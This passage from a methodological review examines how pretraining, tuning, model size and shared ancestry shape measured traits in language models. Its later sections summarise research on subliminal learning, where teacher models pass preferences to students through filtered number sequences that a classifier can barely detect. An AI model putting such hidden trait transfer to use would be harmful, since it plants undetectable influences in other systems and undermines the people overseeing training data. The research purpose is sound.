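The base effect includes every difference between the base models, and OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text. It also includes some of the tuning, because Itzhak and colleagues used different tuning settings for each model. OLMo was tuned for about 5,500 steps with 128 examples each and T5 for about 16,000 steps with 64, so OLMo went through its data about twice and T5 about three times.

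Two other choices may have weakened the effect of the tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu-2 in size, and they used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

They addressed some of this using six models that other groups had made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The two base models are similar in size, and their architectures are much closer than those of OLMo and T5. The six models again clustered better by base model (silhouette score 0.096) than by tuning data (0.014).

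This replication is encouraging but weak evidence. The paper reports no significance for it, and a test could hardly have found any, because there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible grouping has a p-value of 0.1. The base model is also confounded with who did the tuning. The Allen Institute for AI and the team behind the Vicuna chatbot tuned the three Llama models, while a different group, DICE, tuned all three Mistral models. Differences between the Llama and Mistral models could therefore come from the teams' choices of learning rate and data cleaning.

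Separating the effect of the corpus from that of the architecture requires pretraining each architecture on each corpus. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trains three architectures with the same six seeds, on the same sequences of text at the same steps, with the same tokenization. The data therefore can't explain any consistent difference between the architectures. Each of these 18 models was trained on only about two billion tokens, too few for a questionnaire, but the same design would work for larger models. Adding a second corpus and a common tuning dataset would give the experiment that the OLMo and T5 comparison substitutes for.

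Even that experiment should have several pretraining seeds per corpus. Itzhak and colleagues varied the seed only in tuning, so each of their base models is a single pretraining run, and a peculiarity of that run would appear in all six of its tuned copies. With more tuning seeds, they could measure the peculiarity more precisely, but they still couldn't tell whether it came from the run or the corpus.

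### Why tuning dominates in other experiments

The finding that pretraining matters more for cognitive biases and the research on tuning data can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's expressed values, and Liu and colleagues could move a model's political leaning almost anywhere by changing its tuning data. These experiments differ from the one on cognitive biases in several ways that favour one stage or the other.

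One factor is the kind of outcome measured. A dataset can contain explicit stances on immigration, which a model can copy. But few examples in Flan or Tulu-2 specify how much weight to give an irrelevant number in a budgeting decision. A bias of that kind would have to arise indirectly, from many texts in which people reason in a certain way, and pretraining supplies far more of those texts. The Big Five probably fall in between, because tuning examples seldom describe the assistant as agreeable, but nearly every polite answer shows agreeableness.

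The studies also differed in which stage, if any, received data targeted at the trait being measured. Liu and colleagues put answers to survey questions into the tuning data and then asked the models those questions. Tice and colleagues put documents about AI conduct into the pretraining corpus, asked about AI conduct, and tuned every model on the same general data. In both cases, the stage that received the targeted data had the large effect. Itzhak and colleagues targeted neither stage. Their base models and datasets differed in general ways that had no particular connection to cognitive biases, and a good part of what they measured was noise. Theirs is the only one of the three experiments that compares the two stages without favoring one, at least in the choice of data.

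The measures also differ. Bhatia and colleagues measured drift, which leaves out whatever the base model already had, so it can show an effect of pretraining only on how easily a stance moves. Itzhak and colleagues compared the final scores of tuned models, which retain any differences between the base models. On the same set of models, the first method could show large effects of tuning and the second large effects of the base model.

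Suppose two base models score 0.20 and 0.60, and tuning raises each score by 0.30. Someone who measures the change will report that the two models behave identically, while someone who compares the final scores of 0.50 and 0.90 will attribute the whole difference to the base models. Reporting the base score, the tuned score and the change for every model would let readers see both results.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers evidence from models' internal activity that pretraining sets the persona and that tuning, in the paper's words, "only tunes its volume". The paper finds patterns of activity that accompany a trait such as "evil", and adds them to a running model to strengthen the trait. Patterns taken from early pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B still strengthened the traits in the finished assistant. Where tuning suppressed the traits, it did so mainly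 during DPO.

The first half of that claim seems fair, though the evidence comes from one model and four traits. The word "only" is harder to accept. A questionnaire score measures this volume, meaning how strongly a model shows a trait by default. If every model learns what cruelty looks like in pretraining and tuning sets how cruel the assistant is, then differences between released assistants could come almost entirely from tuning, even though none of them learned the trait during tuning.

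### The range of each factor

Whether pretraining or tuning matters more for agreeableness depends on the pretraining corpora and tuning datasets being compared.

The 2×2 example shows why. If we ignore the interaction, the base model's share of the systematic variation is

base effect² / (base effect² + data effect²) = 0.16² / (0.16² + 0.10²) = 72%

If we replaced dataset 2 with a more concentrated version of the same content, and this tripled the data effect to 0.30, the base effect would stay the same but its share would fall to 22%. We could also raise that share to nearly 100% by choosing two almost identical tuning datasets, or lower it to nearly zero by replacing base B with a second seed of base A. Geneticists face the same problem, because genes account for a larger share of the differences in height in a population where everyone eats equally well.

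Published experiments cover very different ranges. Liu and colleagues varied their opinion mixture as widely as possible, and the resulting scores covered almost the whole scale, so no difference between base models could have produced a much wider spread. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 because the developers' tuned versions of these models showed opposite biases on some measures. This was sensible, since a crossed design can only trace a difference that exists, but a pair chosen at random might have shown a smaller base effect.

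It is more useful to report each effect with the change that produced it. For example, another group can test the claim that documents about aligned AI, at 1% of the corpus, lowered misaligned choices by 36 points before tuning and 22 points after it, or the claim that replacing Flan with Tulu-2 changed negativity bias by −0.38. Neither claim depends on how much anything else in the experiment varied, although an interaction could still make the effect different in another model.

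Comparing the shares attributed to pretraining and tuning makes sense for a defined population of models and datasets. Someone choosing among existing base models and general-purpose tuning datasets could sample several of each from those in use, tune every sampled model on every sampled dataset, and find out which choice tends to matter more for a given trait. The OLMo and T5 experiment used two of each, so its answer applies only to those two models and two datasets. A developer who plans to write tuning data to make a model more agreeable has a much wider range of possible data, so the experiments with controlled mixtures are a better guide for that purpose.

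## Comparing models of different sizes

Researchers can plot a trait such as agreeableness against parameter count more easily than against differences in a corpus or tuning dataset, because developers publish size as a single number and release many model families in several sizes. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or the training compute, which is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Developers tend to increase all three together, and they often make their small models differently from their large ones, so a trend across sizes is hard to attribute to parameter count alone.

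### What else changes with size

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the number of pretraining tokens for each size. The other columns follow from its figures.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute relative to 1B | Share of parameters in embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 1 | 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 1,000 | 8 | 17% |
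| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 1,000 | 72 | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | 520 | 189 | 5% |

The largest model has 27 times the parameters of the smallest, but it was also trained on seven times as many tokens. The smallest can't process images and handles shorter texts. If agreeableness rose from 3.2 to 3.6 between them, any of these differences could be the reason. The parameter count is also ambiguous. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that some papers leave out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). Without them, the 1B model has 0.7 billion parameters.

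Qwen 3 models of different sizes don't differ in the amount of pretraining data, since all were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). But the flagship models went through four stages of tuning, including reinforcement learning, while the team tuned the smaller ones mainly by distillation. If small and large Qwen 3 assistants have similar profiles, the small ones may therefore have copied theirs from the large ones.

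*Ministral 3* (2026) describes three models of different sizes that are successive reductions of one larger model. Mistral removed the least important parts of a 24-billion-parameter model to leave 14 billion parameters, then trained the result to match the original's predictions. It cut the 14B model down to 8B and the 8B to 3B in the same way. The tuning also differed between sizes. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning made the 3B reasoning model wordy and repetitive, so Mistral trained it to imitate another model's token probabilities instead. Ability didn't always fall with size. From the 24B parent to the 3B model, scores fell from 79.3 to 59.2 on a trivia test but rose from 55.8 to 60.1 on a mathematics test.

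Distillation may leave some properties of a model unchanged. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by pruning and distillation, with TinyLlama 1.1B, which was trained without a teacher model. The two share an architecture, and both scored 0.831 on a measure of how well a model's internal activity separates true from false statements. It is an open question whether distillation affects trait scores, so a study of size should at least record how the developer made each model.

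### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) defines total parameters as all the weights in the model and active parameters as those that process a given token. The current Gemma family, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), has four dense models and an MoE model with 26 billion total and 3.8 billion active parameters. Its smallest dense model, E2B, has 5 billion parameters, of which 2.3 billion are "effective" and the rest are extra embeddings.

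Neither the total nor the active parameter count of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model gives the size of an equivalent dense model. Qwen Team reports that its MoE base models perform about as well as its dense ones while using a fifth as many active parameters. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) varied the two counts separately across the MoE models they trained. Memorisation improved with total parameters, while reasoning also depended on active compute and the number of training tokens per parameter. A task that measures a trait could draw on either ability, and there is no established rule for which count to use.

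An MoE model's position on a size trend depends on whether size means total or active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, a tenfold difference. If agreeableness rises by 0.2 per tenfold increase in size, the model's expected score differs by 0.2 between the two counts. Estimating the trend from dense models alone and then plotting each MoE model at both counts is safer. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) notes that two MoE models that match on both counts can still differ in width, depth and the arrangement of their experts.

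### A false size effect

Suppose a researcher tests two models from each of two families.

| Model | Parameters | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 1 billion | 3.2 |
| Family A, large | 3 billion | 3.2 |
| Family B, small | 30 billion | 3.8 |
| Family B, large | 70 billion | 3.8 |

Agreeableness doesn't change with size within either of the two model families. But a regression of agreeableness on the logarithm of the parameter count across all four models gives a slope of 0.39 points per tenfold increase, with a correlation of 0.96 and a p-value of 0.04. This trend comes entirely from the difference between the families, which could be due to their tuning data.

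The usual remedy is to give each family its own intercept:

score = family + β × log₁₀(parameters) + noise

Here β is 0, but these four models can't rule out an effect of size, because neither family covers much of the size range. If the scores have a residual standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of β is 0.24, so a true slope of 0.39 would be compatible with the data. A single family with models at 1 and 70 billion parameters would reduce the standard error to 0.08. Researchers should choose families that cover a wide range and overlap in size.

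*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning across languages, selects models in a grid of families and sizes. According to the paper, comparing sizes within a family holds the architecture, tokenizer and pretraining mixture fixed. That is a good reason to use the grid, but models trained on the same mixture may still differ in their number of training tokens and their tuning. The effect of size can also differ by family. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal activity, and found that doubling the model's size multiplied the detector's error by 0.76 in Qwen 3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral 3.

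One badly trained small model can also produce a trend. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) reports that EuroLLM-1.7B did worse on ability tests than the paper's own model of the same size, although EuroLLM's developers had used 13 times as much compute. Any trend that starts from such a weak model looks steep. In a trait study, a small model that barely understands the items will score near the midpoint, so the trait will appear to shift with size towards whatever score a competent large model gets.

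### Several sizes with the same data

The cleanest design trains every size on the same text in the same order. *Pythia* (2023) introduced the best-known suite of this kind, which now runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model saw about 300 billion tokens, so differences in the text can't explain differences between sizes. But the 12B model saw only 25 tokens per parameter, while the 14M model saw more than 21,000. A researcher can keep either the number of tokens or the number of tokens per parameter constant across sizes, but not both.

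The Pythia suite also has some irregularities. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest models to 0.0002 at 1.4 billion parameters, and that the developers trained the 1B model in a different number format. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) finds that the files published for three training steps of the 2.8B model contain identical parameters. Comparing the files' checksums before testing would reveal the duplicates.

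Newer suites vary more than size:

- Nezhurina and colleagues trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on each of nine corpora, with 300 billion tokens at every size. A researcher can check whether a size effect holds across corpora. One corpus, MixtureVitae, moved from near the bottom of the ability ranking at the smallest size to the middle at the largest, so an effect of the corpus may also depend on size.
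- *EvoLM* (2025) released more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters, trained from scratch with known data through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has only two sizes, but it includes the tuned models that questionnaires need.
- *Signal and Noise* (2025) evaluates 25 models that cross five sizes, from 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters, with five token budgets.

The last design can separate the effect of model size from the effect of the number of training tokens. Models of each size were trained on 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 times a standard budget of about 20 tokens per parameter. The 190M model with the largest budget was therefore trained on 38 billion tokens, and the 3.2B model with the smallest on 32 billion. One model of each size was trained on between 26 and 38 billion tokens. Comparing these five models shows the effect of size at a nearly constant number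 of tokens, and comparing the five budgets at one size shows the effect of tokens.

DataDecide has more model sizes, but *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* points out that its larger models are trained on more tokens. Differences between its final checkpoints therefore mix the effects of model size and the amount of training data.

Most of these models are small, and small models do worst on questionnaires. To compare larger models, a researcher could take the released Qwen 3 base models, which were trained on the same number of tokens, and tune them all on one dataset. This avoids differences introduced by Qwen's own tuning, but outsiders can't check what text each model was trained on or in what order.

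### Four ways to match models

Matching models by parameter count is useful for questions about hardware or running costs, but it doesn't control for differences in training. Although Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B are about the same size, *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) lists 9 trillion training tokens for Llama and 2 trillion for Gemma.

Matching models on training compute shows what developers get from the same amount of computation. A 1B model trained on 12 trillion tokens and a 12B model trained on 1 trillion use equal compute, even though they differ twelvefold in both size and amount of training data. For mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, the calculation uses active parameters. For distilled models, it understates the total compute because the student's token count doesn't include the teacher's training.

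Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so models matched on it have learned about equally well from their corpora. The loss should be measured per byte, because models with different tokenizers predict units of different lengths, and on the same text, which should be new to all the models. Even then, models with equal loss can differ in ability. Nakamura and colleagues found that among models with the same training loss, those with more active compute reasoned better.

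Matching on benchmark ability can pair models of very different sizes. Google DeepMind describes the small Gemma 4 E2B as roughly matching Gemma 3 27B. The two scored 43.4 and 42.4 on a test of graduate-level science, but 37.5 and 20.8 on competition mathematics and 60.0 and 67.6 on a broad knowledge test. Because models that match on one benchmark can differ on another, the benchmark should be chosen to test the abilities the trait task requires. A questionnaire mainly requires reading comprehension, while an economic game may require arithmetic.

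### When to adjust for ability

Ability is a confound when it differs between the models for reasons unrelated to the factor under study. Suppose a researcher compares two developers' safety tuning, and one developer started from a much stronger base model. The difference in ability existed before the tuning and could affect the trait scores, so the researcher should choose base models of similar ability or adjust for the difference.

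When size is the factor under study, ability is usually a mediator, so its influence on the trait is part of the effect of size. Suppose a tenfold increase in parameters raises an ability score by 20 points, and each 10 points raises cooperation by 0.1 because the model predicts the other player's moves better. The tenfold increase then raises cooperation by 0.2. A regression that includes both size and ability will give size a coefficient of zero, which would mislead someone who wants to know whether larger models cooperate more.

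Adjusting for test scores can also make size appear to have an effect when it has none. Nezhurina and colleagues found that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, was especially sensitive to instruction-like text in the training corpus. Their 1.7B model scored 0.39 on MMLU after training on MixtureVitae, which contains a lot of such text, and 0.26 after training on the web corpus FineWeb-Edu, although the FineWeb-Edu model did better on average on nine other tasks. If a researcher pairs small and large models with equal MMLU scores, the small models will often be those trained on more instruction-like text. If such text also makes models more agreeable, the small model in each pair will tend to score higher on agreeableness, and larger size will appear to lower it.

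A reasonable practice is to report the size effect without the adjustment first, then with it, and to say which question each figure answers.

### Low trait or failure to understand

The comprehension items suggested for base models show whether a model can rate simple statements, but not whether it understands the trait. *Profile-LLM* (2025) found that prompts failed to bring out personality traits in Gemma 3 1B. To find out why, the researchers told the model to choose the option that shows a given trait. They concluded that the model didn't understand the traits, not that it couldn't follow instructions. But either problem could cause a wrong choice, so the check needs a control in the same format, such as asking the model to choose the option that names a colour. If a model passes the control but fails the trait question, it probably doesn't understand the trait.

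A researcher can test each item by asking the model whether a considerate person would agree or disagree with it, randomizing the order of the two options. A model that guesses would get 15 or more out of 20 such questions right only 2% of the time. The researcher then gives the model the whole questionnaire three times, once with no role, once in the role of a considerate person, and once in the role of an inconsiderate person. The scores here are invented.

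| Model | No role | Considerate role | Inconsiderate role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Medium | 2.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 |

The medium model can score at both ends of the agreeableness scale, and its default score is low. The small model's score of 3.0 barely changes whatever role the model is given, so it doesn't measure the model's agreeableness. The study should report that trait as unmeasured for the small model.

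Excluding models that fail changes the sample. If three of ten small models pass and all ten large ones do, the three are probably unusually capable for their size, so the pass rates belong next to the scores. Models that pass can still have response bias, which falls only weakly with size.

### False-belief reasoning in 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested how 41 open-weight models reason about other people's beliefs. They chose models from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5) for variety in size, training and provider. Of the 41 models, 21 were instruction-tuned.

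In each story, one character puts an object in one place and another character moves it to a new place. The first character either sees the move (the true-belief condition) or is away (the false-belief condition). The story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". The score is the log odds the model assigns to the original place over the new one. Each of the 12 scenarios had 16 versions, which also varied the order in which the places appeared and the wording of the last sentence, for a total of 192 passages.

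The true-belief condition is a control. A model that always favours the second place gets every true-belief passage right and every false-belief passage wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Only a model whose odds change with what the character saw can score higher.

For each model, Trott and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression, which lets the effect of the character's knowledge vary between scenarios, and tested whether removing that effect made the fit worse. After correcting for 41 tests, they found that 14 models were sensitive to the character's knowledge. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for people.

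A regression of accuracy on the logarithm of parameter count, the logarithm of token count and whether the model was instruction-tuned explained 44% of the variance. Only parameter count was significant, with accuracy rising about 8 percentage points per tenfold increase. The trend was uneven, since the most accurate models were versions of OLMo 2 13B, although the sample included OLMo 2 32B.

Trott and colleagues' sample is much better than the single closed model in the earlier study they set out to extend, but the size effect is still partly confounded with family. Their regression has no term for family, even though they found that models from the same family answer alike. The sample includes only one size each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, so only the other three families provide evidence about the effect of size within a family. If Pythia supplies most of the smallest models, its older corpus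 and short training could make the pooled slope too steep, as in the example of families A and B.

The result for tokens is weaker still. All Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens, while Llama 3 saw about 15 trillion. Token count therefore varies mainly between families, and the regression can hardly separate its effect from those of other differences between families. The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that the amount of text is unimportant.

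Prompt format also affects accuracy. In their main analysis, Trott and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same unfinished sentence. When they instead gave the tuned models the passages as chat-format questions, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, about as much as their regression predicts for doubling a model's size.

Trott and colleagues limit their claims to the models they tested. Adding an intercept for each family and reporting separate slopes for OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 would show how much of the 8 points remains within families, without new data. Adjusting for a general reasoning benchmark would be a mistake here, because reasoning about beliefs is the ability under study.

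## Analysing models that share ancestors

The 41 models in Trott and colleagues' false-belief study came from five families. An ordinary regression treats them as 41 independent observations, but models in the same family resemble each other for many reasons besides the factor under study. Several may be tuned versions of one base model, and base models of different sizes may have been trained on the same corpus. Models in different families can also resemble each other, because developers tune them on the same public datasets and on the outputs of the same few strong models. If a base model acquired an unusual trait in pretraining, all ten of its tuned versions may show that trait even though it arose only once.

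The effective sample size is the number of unrelated models that would give an equally precise average. For n models in families of m, where scores within a family correlate at r, it is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the correlation r between models in the same family is 0.6, fifty models in ten families of five give as much information as about 15 unrelated models (50/3.4). Trott and colleagues' 41 models are equivalent to about 8 unrelated models. Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models, in 49 families averaging about five models each, are equivalent to about 72. These figures depend heavily on the assumed value of r. Zierahn and colleagues' panel is equivalent to 111 unrelated models if r is 0.3 and 53 if r is 0.9.

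The formula also assumes families of equal size. If one family had 50 of the 244 models and the other 48 families shared the rest equally, a plain average over models would be only as precise as an average over 29 unrelated models, because the large family would dominate it. Giving less weight to each model in a large family brings that number back up to about 70.

All these figures apply to panel averages and comparisons between families. When a researcher compares each base model with its own tuned versions, a high correlation within families is an advantage. The same panel can therefore be large enough to measure the effect of tuning but much too small to estimate an average or compare families.

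### The same problem in languages and species

In 1889, Francis Galton pointed out that societies are not independent cases, because they inherit customs and exchange them. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes how linguists and biologists later met the same problem and at first tried to solve it by selecting only distantly related languages or species. This wastes a lot of data. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) used 1,626 languages from 175 lineages, so keeping one per lineage would have discarded 89% of them. A researcher with fifty language models in ten families would be left with ten models after keeping one per family.

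Family-level random effects keep all the data. Each family gets its own shift up or down, and the analysis estimates how widely these shifts vary. In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) shows how much accounting for families can change a result. Across 1,182 languages, the number of speakers and the number of speech sounds had a correlation of 0.39. When Jäger split this by family, the correlation was 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them. He concludes that population size doesn't directly affect the number of sounds, and that both probably reflect geography and historical accident.

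A family effect assumes that all members of a family are equally closely related. In a study of languages, it treats Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek. It also treats the Mongolic languages, which began to diverge 700–800 years ago, as no more closely related than the Afro-Asiatic languages, which began to diverge more than 10,000 years ago. In a study of models, a "Llama" effect treats two tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B as no closer to each other than either is to Llama 2 70B. The usual version also assumes that family effects are unrelated to the factor under study, so differences between families can still bias an estimated effect of model size. Adding each family's average size as a separate term prevents this.

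Phylogenetic models replace the family label with a tree whose branches have lengths. Jäger assumes that a trait drifts at random along each branch while being pulled back towards a long-run average. The correlation between two languages is then

r = e^(−λt)

where t is the length of the path between them on the tree and λ is the strength of the pull. If λ is 0.5, two languages at a distance of 1 correlate at 0.61, and two at a distance of 4 at 0.14. The additional detail can settle questions that family effects leave open. Jäger also tested whether languages with more prefixes tend to put prepositions before nouns instead of placing similar words after them. With family effects alone, the within-family correlation could have been anywhere from −0.67 to 0.98. With the tree, it was between 0.07 and 0.62.

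Independent contrasts, a method the biologist Joseph Felsenstein introduced in 1985, also use the tree, but they compare the differences between related models' scores instead of the scores themselves. The scores here are invented.

| Model | Agreeableness | Rate of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Base A, tuned version 1 | 3.9 | 0.60 |
| Base A, tuned version 2 | 3.7 | 0.65 |
| Base B, tuned version 1 | 3.2 | 0.30 |
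| Base B, tuned version 2 | 3.1 | 0.32 |

Across the four models, agreeableness and flattery correlate at 0.94. But within each pair of versions that share a base model, the more agreeable version flatters less. These two differences arose after the versions split from their base model, so they are independent. Agreeableness and flattery rise together only in the third comparison, between the averages of the two pairs. The correlation therefore comes from a single difference between two base models.

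Felsenstein's method assumes that a trait is equally likely to drift up or down and that its variance grows in proportion to branch length, so it divides each contrast by the square root of its expected variance. Phylogenetic regression allows other assumptions, including that traits are pulled towards an average. This assumption seems more realistic for assistants, since most developers tune their models towards a similar helpful manner.

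It's less clear what branch length means for a language model than for a species. It could be the number of training tokens since two models split, or the distance between their parameters, but nobody has established how either relates to changes in a trait. Two base models pretrained from scratch have no common ancestor, although their training text overlaps. For most panels, the records probably support no more detail than family effects with an extra level for the base model.

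Macklin-Cordes and Round suggest first testing whether relatives resemble each other on the trait. One test shuffles the scores among the tips of the tree many times and checks whether relatives are more alike in their real scores than in the shuffled ones. A common measure of how strong this resemblance is becomes unreliable with fewer than 20 tips, so it wouldn't help with a smaller panel.

Shared ancestry also matters when explaining why a trait is common. Jäger and Wahle distinguish three reasons why most languages might share a feature: languages tend to change towards it, a language that had it left many descendants, or the earliest languages happened to have it. Similarly, if 80% of open-weight assistants score high on agreeableness, tuning may tend to produce agreeableness, or a few popular agreeable models may have had many descendants. Researchers can distinguish these explanations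 by counting how often the trait appeared or disappeared between parent and child models, but not by counting how many models have it.

### Models with more than one parent

In a tree, each model has one parent, but some language models have several. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, often by averaging them. A distilled model has both a base model and a teacher. For example, DeepSeek trained Llama and Qwen models on the outputs of its R1 model.

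Linguists and biologists have this problem too, because languages borrow words and bacteria exchange genes. Macklin-Cordes and Round distinguish such direct transfer from similarities caused by a shared environment, which can arise between relatives and non-relatives alike. For language models, the equivalent of a shared environment is the web text that nearly every developer uses. Jäger's phylogenetic models don't account for contact between languages, and he says work on combining descent and contact is in its infancy.

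For language models, a practical alternative is to replace the single family term with separate terms for the base model, the teacher and the tuning dataset. A Llama model distilled from R1 then shares one term with other Llama models and another with other students of R1. A model merged equally from two bases gets half of each base's effect. This approach assumes that the effects are additive, and it works only if the panel includes varied combinations of bases, teachers and datasets. If every Qwen-based student had a Qwen teacher, the analysis couldn't separate the base effect from the teacher effect.

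### Whether traits pass from teacher to student

The teacher term matters only if students inherit traits from their teachers. Students clearly can inherit a trait when the training text expresses it, and, surprisingly, they sometimes inherit one even when the text doesn't express it.

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes their main design as follows. A system prompt or extra training gives a teacher model some trait, such as a preference for owls. The teacher then writes unrelated data, such as number sequences, and the researchers filter out any reference to the trait.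 A student model trained on these numbers names the teacher's favourite animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait.

Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 sequences per teacher and five training seeds. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5 7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In the most extreme case, Qwen was trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to love Donald Trump and then named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. But Qwen became less likely to name dogs, tigers and elephants after training on numbers from teachers prompted to love them. A simple classifier could barely tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, so inspecting the data wouldn't have revealed the problem.

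In these experiments the student and the teacher start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, and they offer a mathematical reason. A teacher is its starting model plus a small change in the parameters. When a student with the same starting parameters imitates any of the teacher's outputs, training tends to move its parameters in the teacher's direction, so it picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a shared start is necessary, because otherwise the two networks would not link the same preferences to the same changes in the numbers.

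*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same pattern with an ability. A Qwen3.6 teacher was trained to count letters and then answered unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved by 16.8 points at counting letters after training on those answers. A Nemotron student trained on the same answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

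### Transfer between families

Liu and colleagues seem to contradict this. For each of their five training paths and three demographic attributes, they chose two Llama 3.1 8B models with opposite leanings as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests, none of which contain opinion questions: WinoGrande (answered with option 1 or 2), MMLU (answered with a letter from A to D) and GSM8K (answered with worked solutions to arithmetic problems). The researchers then trained three small base models on the answers and gave those models the opinion survey.

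The preference gap is the agreement score of the student whose teacher favoured the first group, minus the score of the student whose teacher favoured the second. The table gives averages in percentage points.

| Model | Questions in the teachers' opinion training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Student, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Student, Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
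| Student, OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average gap was positive for every training path, attribute, test and student. But the students acquired only 2–9% of the teachers' gap on the questions from the opinion training, and 3–13% on the others. Being in the same family made no obvious difference, since the OLMo student's gap was at least as large as the Llama student's.

The students may also have inherited a preference for certain option numbers rather than an opinion. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the survey options, the effect of the opinion mixture on the opinion-trained models usually reversed too, so those models had learned to favour certain option numbers as well as certain opinions. On 67% of the religion questions from the training set, the first group's answer has the higher number. A student that chose the higher number 15 points more often, regardless of content,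 would gain about 5 points of agreement with that group, as large as most of the gaps in the table.

Such a habit could pass directly through WinoGrande, where one pair of religion teachers differed by 65 points in how often they answered "1". Liu and colleagues reply that the gap also appeared with MMLU, where the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and with GSM8K, which has no options. The gap can therefore appear even when the training text doesn't display the habit, but the students may still have inherited a habit rather than an opinion, because their survey answers were option numbers. Testing the students with the options reversed would help to distinguish the two.

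Part of the conflict with subliminal learning disappears once we consider the size of the effects. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families and varied what teacher and student share. They trained many students with different settings and counted how many preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among those successful runs only, so it overstates the typical effect.

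| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
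| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these counts were far above chance. Shared starting parameters are therefore not necessary for transfer through numbers, but transfer is much stronger when teacher and student are the same model. An experiment with only a few students could easily miss transfer between families, so finding none would not show that none occurs. Tang and colleagues also warn that the strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

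Whether traits pass between models also depends on the kind of training signal. Tang and colleagues tested a method in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. They found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers. Liu and colleagues' worked solutions and task answers are probably closer to these cases than to number sequences.

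It's uncertain how much of this happens in ordinary development. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach different conclusions about whether it inherited a trait if they used different system prompts.

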